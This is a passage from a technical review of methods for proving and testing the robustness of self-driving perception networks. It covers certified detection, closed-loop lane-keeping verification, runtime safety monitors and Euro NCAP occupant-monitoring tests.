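In the experiments, the disturbances are turns of the car ahead by up to 30 degrees to each side and changes in its distance between 10 and 15 meters. A turn of 30 degrees changes far too many pixels for a single certificate, so Huang and colleagues divided the range into steps of 0.1 degrees and drew 1,000 noisy samples for each, or 600,000 in total. For distance, they used steps of 1 cm.

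To cover the angles within each step, they assume that no angle distorts the input more than the ends of the step do. They checked this assumption in experiments but did not prove it, so the certificate may fail wherever the assumption does.

### What the combined sensors achieved

Huang and colleagues tested one camera detector, one lidar detector and three that combine both sensors, using 62 scenes per movement from the driving simulator CARLA. The table shows the share of scenes in which they certified, with 95% confidence, that the detector's confidence score stays at or above 0.8 or that its box keeps an IoU of at least 0.5. The IoU here compares the volumes of three-dimensional boxes.

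| Detector | Sensors | Confidence, turns up to 20° | Overlap, turns up to 20° | Confidence, 10–15 m | Overlap, 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.81% | 0% | 27.42% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.00% | 69.35% | 61.29% | 48.39% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | Both | 100% | 0% | 85.48% | 0% |

According to the paper's abstract, the certification of combined detectors is "at most 48.39% higher" than that of single-sensor detectors. This figure matches the overlap result for distance, where CLOCs received certificates in 30 of 62 scenes and neither single-sensor detector received any. It is a difference in percentage points for one detector, one movement and one criterion.

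For turns of up to 30 degrees, CLOCs received overlap certificates in 53.23% of scenes, while the single-sensor detectors received none. On confidence at 10 to 15 meters, MVX-Net led the camera detector by 58 points.

Adding a sensor does not always help, either. For turns of up to 20 degrees, the lidar-only detector received overlap certificates in every scene, while CLOCs received them in 69.35% and the other two combined detectors in none. Huang and colleagues conclude that the way a detector combines its sensors also matters, and the table supports this conclusion.

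The "overlapping box" specification requires both criteria to hold in the same scene, and the table does not show how often they do. CLOCs is the only combined detector with certificates for both. At 10 to 15 meters, it is certified for one criterion in 61.29% of the 62 scenes and for the other in 48.39%, so as few as six scenes could be certified for both. A detector that gives a badly placed box a high confidence score, or a well-placed box a low one, would meet one criterion but not the specification.

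Some of the zeros may reflect the method's limits more than the detectors' weaknesses. MVX-Net received no overlap certificates for distance, yet its smoothed version kept sufficient overlap in every scene when Huang and colleagues searched the range for the worst case. The true share of robust scenes could therefore lie anywhere between 0% and 100%. FocalsConv's zero for overlap under turns is more informative because the search found a failure in every scene.

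The simulated scenes were also much easier than real ones. All five detectors had perfect average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, on unchanged simulated data. On real street scenes from KITTI, the camera detector reached 19.03% and the others between about 78% and 86%. Huang and colleagues also used the same simulated town to train the detectors and to certify them. They limited the distance to 15 meters because every detector got much worse by that point. A car at 50 km/h needs about 14 meters to stop at a deceleration of 7 m/s², even if it starts braking immediately, so a certified detection of a car 10 to 15 meters ahead would often come too late to prevent a collision.

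### Sampling an unmodified detector

Liu and colleagues leave the detector as it is and accept a weaker guarantee. They add random changes to an image and estimate how often the object disappears. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the detector's network on random changes to the image and compute a region that very likely contains nearly all of its outputs.
2. Use an optimization program to check every output in that region, including the effects of suppression. The object is safe if one candidate box always has the right class, enough confidence and enough overlap, and no badly placed box can suppress it.
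3. If the program finds an output that violates the specification, estimate whether the network can produce anything close to it. If not, remove that part of the region and check again.

With 37,000 samples, the method can guarantee with 98% confidence that at most 2% of the random changes make the object disappear. According to the paper, two earlier methods would need more than 11 million and more than 100 million samples for the same guarantee.

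But a much simpler test would support the same claim. If engineers draw 194 random changes to an image and the detector finds the pedestrian every time, they can be 98% confident that the failure rate is at most 2%, by the calculation used earlier for test images. The larger sample adds a region that covers all of the network's outputs at once, and a check of combinations of boxes that may not have occurred in any sample. This can reveal weaknesses that a simple count would miss, but it doesn't make the final statement about probability any stronger.

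Liu and colleagues tested eight standard YOLO networks on more than 520 objects in 100 everyday photographs, limiting changes to 1/255 or 2/255 per pixel value. Of the detections they certified at an IoU threshold of 0.5, between 98.6% and 100% survived a million random changes, depending on the network and the limit. They did not use larger limits because a few samples were then enough to find a failure, which is a reason for concern about standard detectors.

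They also computed lower bounds on the IoU and compared them with the lowest values that an attack program found. The average difference was 0.39 to 0.53, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 to 0.62 for the closest earlier method on the same networks. Liu and colleagues interpret the smaller difference as a tighter bound, but an average of absolute differences does not show whether the bounds were above or below the attack's results. A bound far below the attack's result is loose, while the attack can find a value below the bound because the guarantee covers only random changes.

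### Random changes and worst cases

At 30 images a second, each with fresh noise, the 2% limit allows an average of one missed detection every 1.7 seconds.

A low failure rate under random noise is also weak evidence of robustness to other changes in the same set. If a cloud passes and every pixel value rises by two brightness steps, the new image lies within a radius of 2/255. Independent noise almost never raises all 1.2 million values together, so the samples will practically never include such an image, although an attacker could search for one directly.

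However, engineers can choose what to sample. The guarantee holds for any distribution from which they can draw independent samples, so they could sample fog strengths, camera angles or smudge positions. The guarantee would then allow exceptions for, say, at most 2% of fog strengths, weighted by how often each occurs on the vehicle's routes. If the weather records used for those weights are wrong, the 2% figure is wrong too.

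### Comparing the guarantees

| | Deterministic proof | Randomized smoothing | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | No image in the set violates the specification | No image in the set violates the specification | At most a stated share of random images violates it |
| Model | Original network, in exact arithmetic | Network with added noise and a vote or median | Original detector |
| Chance of a false guarantee | None if the verifier is sound | 5% in the camera and lidar tests | 2% in the YOLO tests |
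| Image size in the detector results above | 52 × 52 | 64 × 87, plus lidar | 640 × 640 |
| Covers deliberate attacks within the set | Yes | Yes | No |

Sampling gives a weaker guarantee than a proof, but engineers can run the samples on the car's own computer, so the result includes the rounding errors that exact-arithmetic proofs ignore. It can also include non-maximum suppression and any other software between the network and the final list of objects.

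For fog or a tilted camera, a bound on the failure rate may be enough, because no attacker is choosing the worst case. The detector in the earlier example fails only at fog strengths between 0.41 and 0.44. If all strengths from 0 to 1 are equally likely, its failure rate is 3%, so a guarantee that the rate is at most 2% would rule out this failure, but it would still allow one between 0.41 and 0.42.

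Stricter limits are practical when few parameters vary. To lower the limit from 2% to 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence, engineers need about 39,000 samples per scene without a failure. Testing 3,000 pedestrian scenes would therefore take 117 million network runs, or about 33 hours on a computer that handles 1,000 images a second. Even that many random samples would provide no guarantee against an attacker who can choose the worst sticker or pixel pattern.

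## From a bound on one image to a safe vehicle

Each certificate described so far covers a single image and its altered versions. A moving car processes a stream of images, and its response to each one affects the next. If the network steers slightly too far right, the next image shows the road from further right. This feedback is called closed-loop operation. Engineers have to connect proofs about single images to closed-loop operation before they can claim anything about how the car drives.

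### How steering errors add up

Take a car that travels at speed v and has a distance L between its axles. If its steering is off by a small angle Δδ, in radians, its heading drifts by vΔδ/L every second. The car therefore moves sideways faster and faster, and after T seconds its offset is

y = v²T²Δδ/(2L).

Ghalan and colleagues use this formula to work out how much steering error a lane allows. In their simulator, the lane is 3.5 meters wide and the car, including its mirrors, is 2.164 meters wide, which leaves 0.668 meters on each side. The car travels at 8.94 m/s (20 mph), and its axles are 3.005 meters apart. They assume that a steering error lasts 1.85 seconds before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane. The largest tolerable error is then

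Δδ = 2 × 3.005 × 0.668/(8.94² × 1.85²) = 0.0147 radians,

or 0.84 degrees. The networks express steering as a fraction of a 70-degree maximum, so the tolerance is 0.0120.

Suppose a specification requires the steering on every image to be within 1 degree of the correct angle. Meeting such a specification is neither sufficient nor necessary for staying in the lane. A constant error of 0.9 degrees would satisfy it but take this car out of its lane within 1.85 seconds. Steering 5 degrees too far left for 0.2 seconds and then 5 degrees too far right for 0.2 seconds would violate it but move the car sideways by only 9 cm.

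The large error is harmless only because the opposite error cancels it. Without that cancellation, the car would point 3 degrees off course and cross the line about 1.3 seconds later unless the network steered back. Whether it steers back depends on how it responds to images from an off-course car, which may be rare in its training data. Ghalan and colleagues prepared their networks by letting each one drive, using a reference controller to compute the correct steering whenever the car drifted, and adding the images from those moments to the training data with the correct steering.

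The tolerance shrinks with the square of the speed. At 60 mph, with the same 1.85 seconds, it would be less than 0.1 degrees.

### Four steering networks in a simulator

Ghalan and colleagues wanted to predict from single images whether a car would stay in its lane. They used two roads in the CARLA simulator, a highway loop and an arterial road with tighter bends, and trained two networks for each. One network learned only from clear images, while the other also learned from images in fog, at night and in low sun, which put the whole arterial road in shadow. The highway networks have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs, and the arterial networks have 50,944 and 101,888. The networks steer five times a second, and a separate controller holds the speed at 20 mph on both roads.

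As described earlier, the perturbation set consists of blends between a clear and a degraded image from the same camera position:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_degraded − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1.

At s = 1, the fog, darkness or low sun is at full strength. The verification has four steps:

1. Take a pair of images at every eighth steering command, or about every 14 meters, and divide the range of s into 16 parts.
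2. Use CROWN to bound how far the steering on any blend can differ from the steering on the clear image.
3. Average these differences over the whole lap.
4. Certify the network for this condition if the average cannot exceed 0.0120 in either direction, even when s changes from one position to the next.

They average the differences because brief errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. They first used the worst single image, but this criterion rejected networks that drove well.

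The arterial lap has 133 positions, so testing every combination of ten strengths per position would take 10^133 drives. The calculation takes a few minutes on one graphics processor, about as long as simulating one driving test.

### How well the proofs predicted the driving

Each network drove three laps with each condition at full strength, and a lap failed if the car left its lane. The table omits clear weather because comparing clear images with themselves always gives a difference of zero.

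| Road and training images | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Stayed in lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway, all four conditions | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified |
| Arterial, clear only | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
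| Arterial, all four conditions | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, certified |

The proofs agreed with the driving in all six highway cases and four of the six arterial ones. In the other two, the network drove safely but received no certificate, because the specification lets the strength change along the road. Ghalan and colleagues found sequences of strengths that pushed the average to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night, but no constant strength pushed it above the tolerance. Real fog can be patchy, but its changes are unlikely to all push the car in the same direction.

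At full strength, the arterial network trained only on clear images had an average steering difference of 0.69 times the tolerance in fog and 0.37 times in low sun, so a check at full strength alone would have certified it for both conditions. The worst cases came at intermediate strengths, with 1.01 times the tolerance at a fog strength of 0.41 and 1.87 times at a low-sun strength of 0.60.

### Weak points in the steering study

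The agreement on the highway is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ghalan and colleagues chose the 1.85 seconds to fit the steering errors at which cars began to leave the lane on that road. But they did not adjust this time for the arterial, and the highway verdicts stay the same when it varies by a factor of 1.7.

Some arterial results are more sensitive. With 1.84 seconds instead of 1.85, the worst single fog strength would fall just within the tolerance. With 1.5 seconds, a typical reaction time for a surprised driver, the tolerance would be about 50% larger, and the sequences that ruled out two certificates would no longer exceed it.

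Nobody has driven the car with this network at the intermediate strengths, so we don't know whether it would leave its lane there. Ghalan and colleagues use these strengths to explain the failed laps in fog and low sun. But the car drove those laps at full strength and left its lane every time, even though the calculated average there was well within the tolerance. The method withheld both certificates, which matches the outcome, but its calculation for full strength would have predicted success.

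One possible reason is that an average over a lap can hide a local error. If the steering error is twice the tolerance at five consecutive positions, it adds only 10/133 of the tolerance, or about 0.08, to the lap average. Those five positions span more than six seconds of driving, and the car would leave its lane after about 1.3 seconds. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel in the average, although they would not cancel on the road. For example, a network that turns too little in both left and right bends could have an average error near zero.

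The tolerance also assumes that the car starts in the middle of the lane. On the arterial, the network trained on all four conditions drifted up to 0.40 meters from the center in clear weather, which uses most of the 0.668 meters available. In low sun, the only informative condition for which it received a certificate on this road, it drifted 0.67 meters and passed with practically no room left.

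A moving average over about two seconds would be a better criterion than the lap average, because it would let brief errors cancel without hiding a longer one. Engineers would need to verify every steering command instead of every eighth, which would take about eight times as much computation. They should also drive the network at the strengths the verifier identifies as worst.

Fog on the arterial may also be difficult for other reasons. In a separate trial, Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 more networks on all four conditions and gave them a stricter driving test. None passed, and every network that reached the fog stage failed that stage.

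### Following the car step by step

Even with a better average, the proof covers only images from the recorded route. If an error moves the car off that route, the camera records images that the proof does not cover. Closed-loop verification deals with this by tracking every state the car could be in.

For emergency braking, the verifier might start with all distances between 50 and 51 meters from an obstacle and all speeds between 10 and 10.5 m/s. It computes limits on the images the camera could produce, the braking commands the network could give, and the distances and speeds the car could have a fraction of a second later. It repeats the calculation from these new limits until it proves that the car stops in time or can no longer rule out a collision. Each round starts from limits that are slightly too wide, so the error accumulates, and a proof can fail even though the car would stop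 in time.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, reduce this looseness by combining several methods. They divide the starting states into small cells and simulate many drives to look for crashes. For the remaining cells, they compute limits on the states the car could reach, splitting them where they are too wide. If that fails, they analyze several time steps together, which preserves the connections between one step and the next. Finally, they work backward from a collision to check whether the car could reach any state that leads to one.

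On an emergency-braking benchmark with grayscale images, the method resolved every starting state, while the best earlier verifier left 38% unresolved. On a version with color images, for which nobody had reported verification results, it resolved more than 80%. A cell of starting states counts as resolved if the method either proves it safe or finds a crash in it, so these figures can include cells where the car crashes.

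This improves on checking recorded images because the proof includes how each braking command changes the next image. But both results depend on a learned model of the camera, and the guarantee applies to a real car only as far as that model matches the images from the car's camera. Braking is also a simpler task than following a winding road in traffic.

### Giving the controller an error limit

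Engineers can analyze images and motion separately. They first bound the perception network's error, then prove that the controller keeps the car safe despite any error within that bound.

Suppose a car is 0.4 meters from the center of its lane, and every second its controller removes half the offset the network reports. If the network's error is at most 0.2 meters, the largest possible offset after each second is half the previous limit plus 0.1 meters. The limit falls from 0.4 to 0.3, then to 0.25, and approaches 0.2 meters. The car therefore stays within the 0.668 meters available, and the only fact about the network used in the proof is its largest error.

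Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) demonstrate the two halves on separate systems in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*. For perception, they verified small networks that classify handwritten digits as even (output 0) or odd (output 1). In one network, changing every pixel by up to 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale could shift the output by about 0.1 on average. For the worst of 100 images, the limit was nearly 0.3.

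The control experiment used an electric motor whose speed and current must stay within set limits. With an error of up to 0.05 in both measurements, one controller provably keeps the motor within its limits for the next 15 steps, or 0.3 seconds. With an error of 0.1, the proof failed. Engineers could use such a result as a target for the perception network, but the digit and motor experiments measure different quantities, so together they do not prove that a complete system is safe.

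Wang and colleagues also assume that the network is exactly right on undisturbed images. Real perception systems make mistakes even in good conditions, and a perception contract can allow for them. The contract states which outputs the system may give in each situation, and researchers usually construct it from labeled data. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), earlier work used contracts to prove that a car stays in its lane. However, the researchers could only use recorded data to check that the perception system met its contract. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) describes those early applications as relatively simple, with a fixed range of environmental conditions.

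A contract can also work in the opposite direction, from the network's output to the possible true values. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a model that turns a drone's estimate into a set that contains the true value with high probability. A controller that accounted for the whole set landed the drone safely, while one without the set failed.

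Engineers could combine a contract with a robustness proof by measuring the network's error on ordinary images, proving a bound on the error that fog or a tilted camera can add, and giving the controller the sum. The measured error would still be a statistical estimate, so they would have to measure it on the roads and in the conditions where the car will operate.

### Verifying the last layers of an Audi network

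Some requirements concern what an image shows, such as "if the road bends right, the network must not steer far left". No simple formula describes all images of a road that bends right. Even if one did, a network for full camera images may have too many neurons to verify.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, addressed both problems in a network developed by Audi. It is a backup system that turns a camera image into the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face. Their method, presented in 2020, works as follows:

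1. Choose a layer near the output and train a small additional network to recognize from its values whether the road bends right.
2. Run the training images through the original network and record the range of each value in that layer, along with the differences between neighboring values.
3. Try to prove that no combination of values within these ranges makes the additional network report a right bend while the original network suggests steering far left.
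4. While the car is driving, check that the values stay within the recorded ranges, and give a warning if they do not.

This is an example of assume-guarantee reasoning. The proof assumes that the values in a chosen layer stay within certain ranges, and a monitor checks this assumption during the drive. The verifier can ignore the earlier layers because an image affects the output only through the chosen layer's values.

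The researchers proved that the network does not suggest steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight in a right bend, and they suspect the network itself is the main reason. The second requirement matters more on the road because going straight in a bend is a more likely mistake than turning the wrong way.

The proof also depends on the additional network recognizing every right bend, and it may not cover bends that the network misses. For other features, the researchers could not train a useful recognizer. Their recognizer for vehicles in adjacent lanes did hardly better than chance, probably because the original network discards this information before the last layers. The training data came from one segment of a German highway, so a car on a different road might trigger the warning often.

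### A highway proof that assumes known positions

Researchers can prove much more if a car has the exact positions and speeds of other vehicles. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves that a car following certain rules never collides with another car in the same lane, however long the trip. The paper uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, and KeYmaera X, a program that checks the proofs.

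The basic rule for following another car is that, if both brake, they must come to a stop without touching. Suppose both travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The car in front can brake at up to 8 m/s², but the car behind can rely on only 5 m/s². Their stopping distances are

30²/(2 × 8) = 56 meters and 30²/(2 × 5) = 90 meters.

The car behind therefore needs a gap of at least 34 meters when it starts to brake. If it checks the situation only once a second, it may travel another 30 meters before braking, so it needs about 64 meters. The proof covers every combination of speeds and braking strengths within stated limits. It holds for trips of any length because a car that follows the rule at one moment can still follow it at the next.

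Prebet and colleagues then tested whether neural networks follow the rule. The networks receive positions and speeds as numbers, not images, and choose whether to brake, keep their speed or accelerate. For the first network, a verifier found 14,917 regions of inputs that lead to a forbidden choice. The researchers simulated examples from these regions and observed 538 crashes in normal traffic and 3,593 when the car in front braked hard. The simulator's cars rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond.

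A second network, trained with frequent emergency braking, completed 1,000 test runs without a crash. By the calculation used earlier for test images, its crash rate in similar runs is at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations of examples from them produced thousands of crashes. This is strong evidence that verification can find failures that testing misses, at least for a small network with few inputs.

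Neither network met the specification, but a monitor can still use the proof. It checks each choice against the rule, and if the choice is unsafe, one kind of monitor brakes while the other selects the network's next-best safe option. The first network crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 runs in which the car in front braked hard when it had no monitor, but never crashed with either kind.

The proof depends on accurate measurements, which a camera may not provide. With the road camera from the previous sections, the bottom of a car 64 meters ahead appears 7.5 pixels below the horizon. If the detector places it one pixel too high, the estimated distance becomes 74 meters. To be sure of a 64-meter gap, the self-driving car would have to keep an apparent gap of 74 meters, plus a further margin for errors in the measured speed of the car ahead.

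The simulator also failed to match the mathematical model. In its original configuration, the "brake" command could make the car accelerate, because it only lowered the target speed by one step and the new target could still be above the current speed. In 181 simulated cases in normal traffic, the car crashed even when it braked as hard as it could, which contradicts the proof. These crashes occurred because the simulator's time steps were too coarse, and they disappeared with finer steps.

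### Checking evidence while the car drives

A monitor that relies on the car's normal perception is only as reliable as that perception, but giving the monitor its own perception system creates another problem. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) argues that a monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions. A conventional monitor can hardly meet all three requirements.

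A simple monitor might brake whenever 10% of lidar readings come from nearby objects, but then snowflakes could stop the car on an empty road. With a threshold of 90%, the car wouldn't brake for snow, but it may not brake for a motorcycle either. Software that distinguishes snowflakes from obstacles would solve the problem, but it would make the monitor harder to verify.

Their solution works like the monitor of Guajardo and colleagues described earlier, which checks lidar evidence supplied by the main system. Checking this evidence can be much easier than finding it, so the main system does the hard part, removing the snowflakes, before it submits the remaining points. If neighboring points are at most 20 cm apart in both directions, any object more than 20 cm wide and 20 cm high must contain at least one of them, so it cannot be hidden within the stopping distance.

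If the main system mistakes a branch for snow and removes the branch's points, this leaves a gap, and the monitor rejects the evidence. Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor accepted the evidence when there was only confetti ahead and rejected it when the main system had removed the cables. The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the main system, and the researchers proved by hand that it meets its specification.

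The guarantee does not cover thin poles, which can fit between the lidar points. The monitor also cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. The design requires the lidar to sign its readings, but the prototype did not yet verify that the readings came from the lidar.

Checking camera evidence is harder. Another version of the monitor checks that the lane lines detected by the main system are parallel and the right distance apart, then looks for matching marks in the image. On recorded drives, it caught several errors by openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, but it also rejected lane lines that were badly faded or hidden behind cars waiting at a traffic light.

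### What the car does when a check fails

In the demonstration by Jackson and colleagues, the monitor triggers a stop if it rejects the evidence or receives none for 0.8 seconds. On a real road, this rule could cause accidents. If the monitor wrongly rejected one image in 10,000, at 30 images a second, a car that braked after every rejection would brake needlessly about every five and a half minutes. Drivers behind would not expect it, and a car that stopped in its lane could block traffic or an ambulance.

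Waiting for several failed checks in a row would prevent many false alarms, but not those with a lasting cause. At 50 km/h, a car takes more than two seconds to pass 30 meters of faded lane line, so a rule that allowed 0.8 seconds of failed checks would still stop the car. If the danger were real, the car would travel another 11 meters during those 0.8 seconds. Uber's one-second delay before braking shows how dangerous suppressing false alarms this way can be.

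A car could also run a robustness verifier on each new image and use the network's output only when the verifier certifies it. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) point out in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* that the system then needs a fallback for every image without a certificate, which can make the system less reliable or less available.

In the earlier certified-training results for the standard-width network at 2/255, a system that required certificates would have rejected a correct answer for more than one image in six. The verifier used there could also take many minutes per image, while a car has about a thirtieth of a second. Faster methods exist, but they usually certify fewer images.

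The fallback therefore needs its own safety analysis. Handing control to a person is risky because people lose concentration when they supervise a system and rarely have to intervene. A second sensor can help if fog or glare does not affect it in the same way. Slowing down is often a better first response than stopping. In the formula above, halving the speed quadruples the steering error the car can tolerate. It also reduces the braking distance to about a quarter. If the checks still fail, the car can look for a safe place to stop.

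## What passenger monitoring has to detect

An error in a cabin network rarely affects the driving, whereas an error in a road network can steer the car out of its lane. The cabin error may do no harm until the car crashes or someone locks it. If the network in the running example classifies the adult in the right rear seat as "empty seat", the belt reminder may not sound, and after a crash the car may report one occupant too few to the emergency services.

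Passenger monitoring covers several tasks, and each one controls a different response:

| Task | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Is the seat occupied? | Whether the belt reminder sounds |
| Does the belt run across the body? | Whether the belt can hold the person in a crash |
| Adult, child or child seat? | Whether the front airbag is on |
| How big is the person? | How strongly the belt and airbag restrain them |
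| Is the person sitting in a dangerous position? | Whether the car gives a warning or adapts the airbag |
| Is a child alone in the parked car? | Whether the car calls for help or cools the cabin |
| How many people are on board? | How many people rescuers look for |

Unlike passenger monitoring, driver monitoring mostly tracks the eyes and head to judge whether the driver is paying attention. ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) describes new rating rules that target distracted, impaired and unresponsive drivers. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) covers these, and a separate protocol covers occupants.

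### What each sensor misses

A seat sensor measures the load on the cushion, often through a fluid-filled bladder. It works in the dark and records no images, but it cannot distinguish a child from a bag of the same weight. Belting a child seat tightly adds to the measured load, and leaning on the door reduces it. The sensor also cannot detect where the belt runs.

A near-infrared camera illuminates the cabin with light that people can't see, so it works at night. It can show seat belts, child seats and posture, but not what is hidden behind a blanket or a seatback, and direct sunlight can overpower its own light.

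A depth camera measures the distance to each point, often by timing reflected infrared light. A person in a dark coat is easier to distinguish from a dark seat by shape than by brightness. But blankets and seatbacks block a depth camera's view too, and a belt lying flat against the chest hardly changes the measured distance.

Radio waves pass through a blanket, so radar can detect the small movements of a breathing chest underneath. However, the picture is coarse. Radar may not separate two children sitting side by side, a pet can be mistaken for a child, and the signal doesn't show whether a belt lies correctly.

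No single sensor covers all the tasks. A carmaker could use radar to find a sleeping infant and a camera to check belts and posture, but it would then need evidence that both sensors and the software that combines them work.

### Euro NCAP's 30 points

Euro NCAP awards up to 30 points for these tasks. Version 1.2 of Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Occupant Monitoring Protocol* (2026), published in July, divides them into ten for seatbelt use, ten for occupant classification and ten for presence:

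| Group | Part | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt use | Belt routing | 5 | Warning a driver who has only the buckle fastened (2), the whole belt behind the back (1) or the diagonal part behind the back (2) |
| Seatbelt use | Rear seats | 5 | Detecting an unbelted adult, in proportion to the share of rear seats covered |
| Classification | Passenger airbag | 4 | Switching it automatically (4), advising the driver (2 or 3) or providing a manual switch (1) |
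| Classification | Stature | 4 | Adapting the restraints to the driver (3) and front passenger (1) |
| Classification | Out of position | 2 | Responding when the front passenger's head is within 20 cm of the dashboard (1) or their feet are on it (1) |
| Presence | Child presence | 5 | Responding to a child left behind (up to 4) or one who climbs in alone (up to 1) |
| Presence | Crash occupancy | 5 | Including the number of adults (4) and children in child seats (1) in the automatic emergency call |

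Eight of the 30 points concern only the driver. The belt-routing tests, for example, do not yet cover passengers, although Euro NCAP may add other seats in 2029.

For crash occupancy, the car must detect adults in every seat, whether or not they are wearing belts. Counting fastened buckles is not enough, because it would miss unbelted passengers and count a belt fastened across an empty seat as a passenger.

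The car has up to 30 seconds to warn about a misused belt or a dangerous posture. A camera recording 30 images a second takes 900 images in that time, so a cabin network can correct a brief error, which an emergency-braking system cannot do. The extra images don't help when the cause of the error persists, such as a thick coat that hides the belt for the whole trip.

The tests also leave out some difficult cases. Testers check belt routing in snug clothing. For posture, they use real people in normal clothing and avoid "unrealistic and complex edge cases".

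### When the airbag must be on or off

Euro NCAP's *Automatic Passenger Airbag Disabling* (2025) requires the airbag to be off for any rear-facing child seat and on for a 5th percentile woman (smaller than about 95% of women) or anyone larger. The laboratory tests this requirement with a real person. When the occupant changes, the car has ten seconds to update the airbag indicator.

Between these two cases, manufacturers choose their own strategy. They may leave the airbag on for a child in a forward-facing seat if they show that this is no more dangerous for the child than turning it off.

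This freedom matters because weight alone cannot separate all children from all adults. Euro NCAP's definition of an adult starts at 47 kg. A ten-year-old who weighs 45 kg and sits on a 2 kg booster puts the same load on the seat as a 47 kg adult. If the airbag is safe for both, the system doesn't need to tell them apart.

### A newborn under a blanket

Child presence has the most detailed test scenarios. A car can't earn these points just by remembering that someone opened a rear door before the trip. It has to sense a sign of life, such as breathing or movement. Euro NCAP's *Child Presence Detection Evaluation* (2025) includes

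- a newborn asleep in a rear-facing seat, under a blanket and with a sunshade over the opening,
- children aged one, three and six, both asleep and awake,
- a three-year-old who has climbed into an unlocked car and is kneeling in a footwell.

In the test, sleeping children keep their heads and limbs still, so breathing is their only movement. The test sets the breathing rate at 30 breaths a minute for a newborn and 18 for a six-year-old. After someone locks the car, the system has 15 seconds to start its first warning. In that time, the newborn takes about seven breaths and the six-year-old takes four or five.

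If the child is still there, a second series of warnings must start within 90 seconds of the end of the first and continue for at least 20 minutes. For full points, the car must also intervene, for instance by running the air conditioning, unlocking the doors or contacting someone who can rescue the child. It must normally intervene within ten minutes of being locked. If a child climbs into an unlocked car, the first warning may come up to ten minutes after the door closes.

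The laboratory checks only a few of these situations. It uses a newborn test dummy in two child-seat setups and a three-year-old dummy or child in a footwell. If the system distinguishes children from adults, the laboratory adds a six-year-old. If these four setups were a random sample, passing all four would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 53%. The setups are deliberately difficult, so engineers learn more from them than from four random ones, but most of the evidence has to come from the manufacturer.

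### What manufacturers have to show

The manufacturer supplies that evidence in a dossier. For child presence, the dossier must describe the sensors, the areas they cover, their detection thresholds and possible interference from sunlight or radio waves. It must also identify the worst case and include different positions of the empty seats, which can block a sensor's view. A camera system also needs demonstrations by day and at night.

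If the system uses machine learning, the dossier must describe the samples behind it, including their number and the occupants' ages and sizes. The samples must cover children from newborns to six-year-olds. Developers may not rely on test dummies alone, because real children breathe in more varied ways.

None of this is a robustness proof, and neither the protocol nor its three technical bulletins requires one. Euro NCAP generally uses "robustness" to mean performance across more varied tests. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* (Palao, Schram and colleagues) describes this approach for collision avoidance, where it involves a wider range of scenario parameters.

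The stature rules come closer to the idea behind a specification. Euro NCAP's *Occupant Stature Classification Dossier Guidance* (2026) asks manufacturers to explain what the car does if it cannot classify someone, and to show that the head, neck, chest and abdomen avoid the worst injury rating if the system puts a person in the neighboring size class. A small woman, for example, should still have acceptable protection with the settings for an average man. The system may therefore make some errors, as long as their consequences stay within limits.

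This tolerance has a safety purpose. Ellway, Sandner and colleagues report in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* that carmakers design restraints mainly for a mid-sized man because legislation requires nothing more, and that older occupants have about twice the injury risk of younger ones. Adapting the restraints can help occupants who differ from that standard, but only if a wrong classification doesn't leave them worse off.

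### Five stars without child detection

Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, and a car can earn five stars without performing every task. The Škoda Peaq earned five stars in 2026 without child presence detection or posture monitoring, according to ecomento's *Euro NCAP* (2026). The Kia Seltos received full marks for detecting belt misuse and dangerous postures. Business Motoring's *AION, GEELY, Leapmotor achieve max rating under Euro NCAP regulations* reports five stars for the AION UT, which has no child presence detection, and for the Leapmotor B05, which has it but does not recognize feet on the dashboard.

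Occupant monitoring makes up 30 of the 100 points for "Safe Driving", one of four areas in the Euro NCAP rating. Child presence and posture together are worth seven. From 2028, five stars will require at least 80% in each area, according to La Tribune Auto's *Le protocole d'évaluation Euro NCAP des technologies de sécurité embarquées profondément renforcé*. A car that lost all seven points could still reach 93, while one that lost all 30 could reach only 70. The stricter rule will therefore push carmakers to monitor passengers in some way without forcing them to detect a forgotten child.

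### What the law requires

In the US, NHTSA's rulemaking on Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208 gives manufacturers two main options for protecting children from airbag injuries. The car can turn the passenger airbag off automatically when a child is in the seat, or the airbag can inflate gently enough to meet injury limits for child-sized dummies. Regulators check compliance with physical tests and do not ask for a proof about the classifier.

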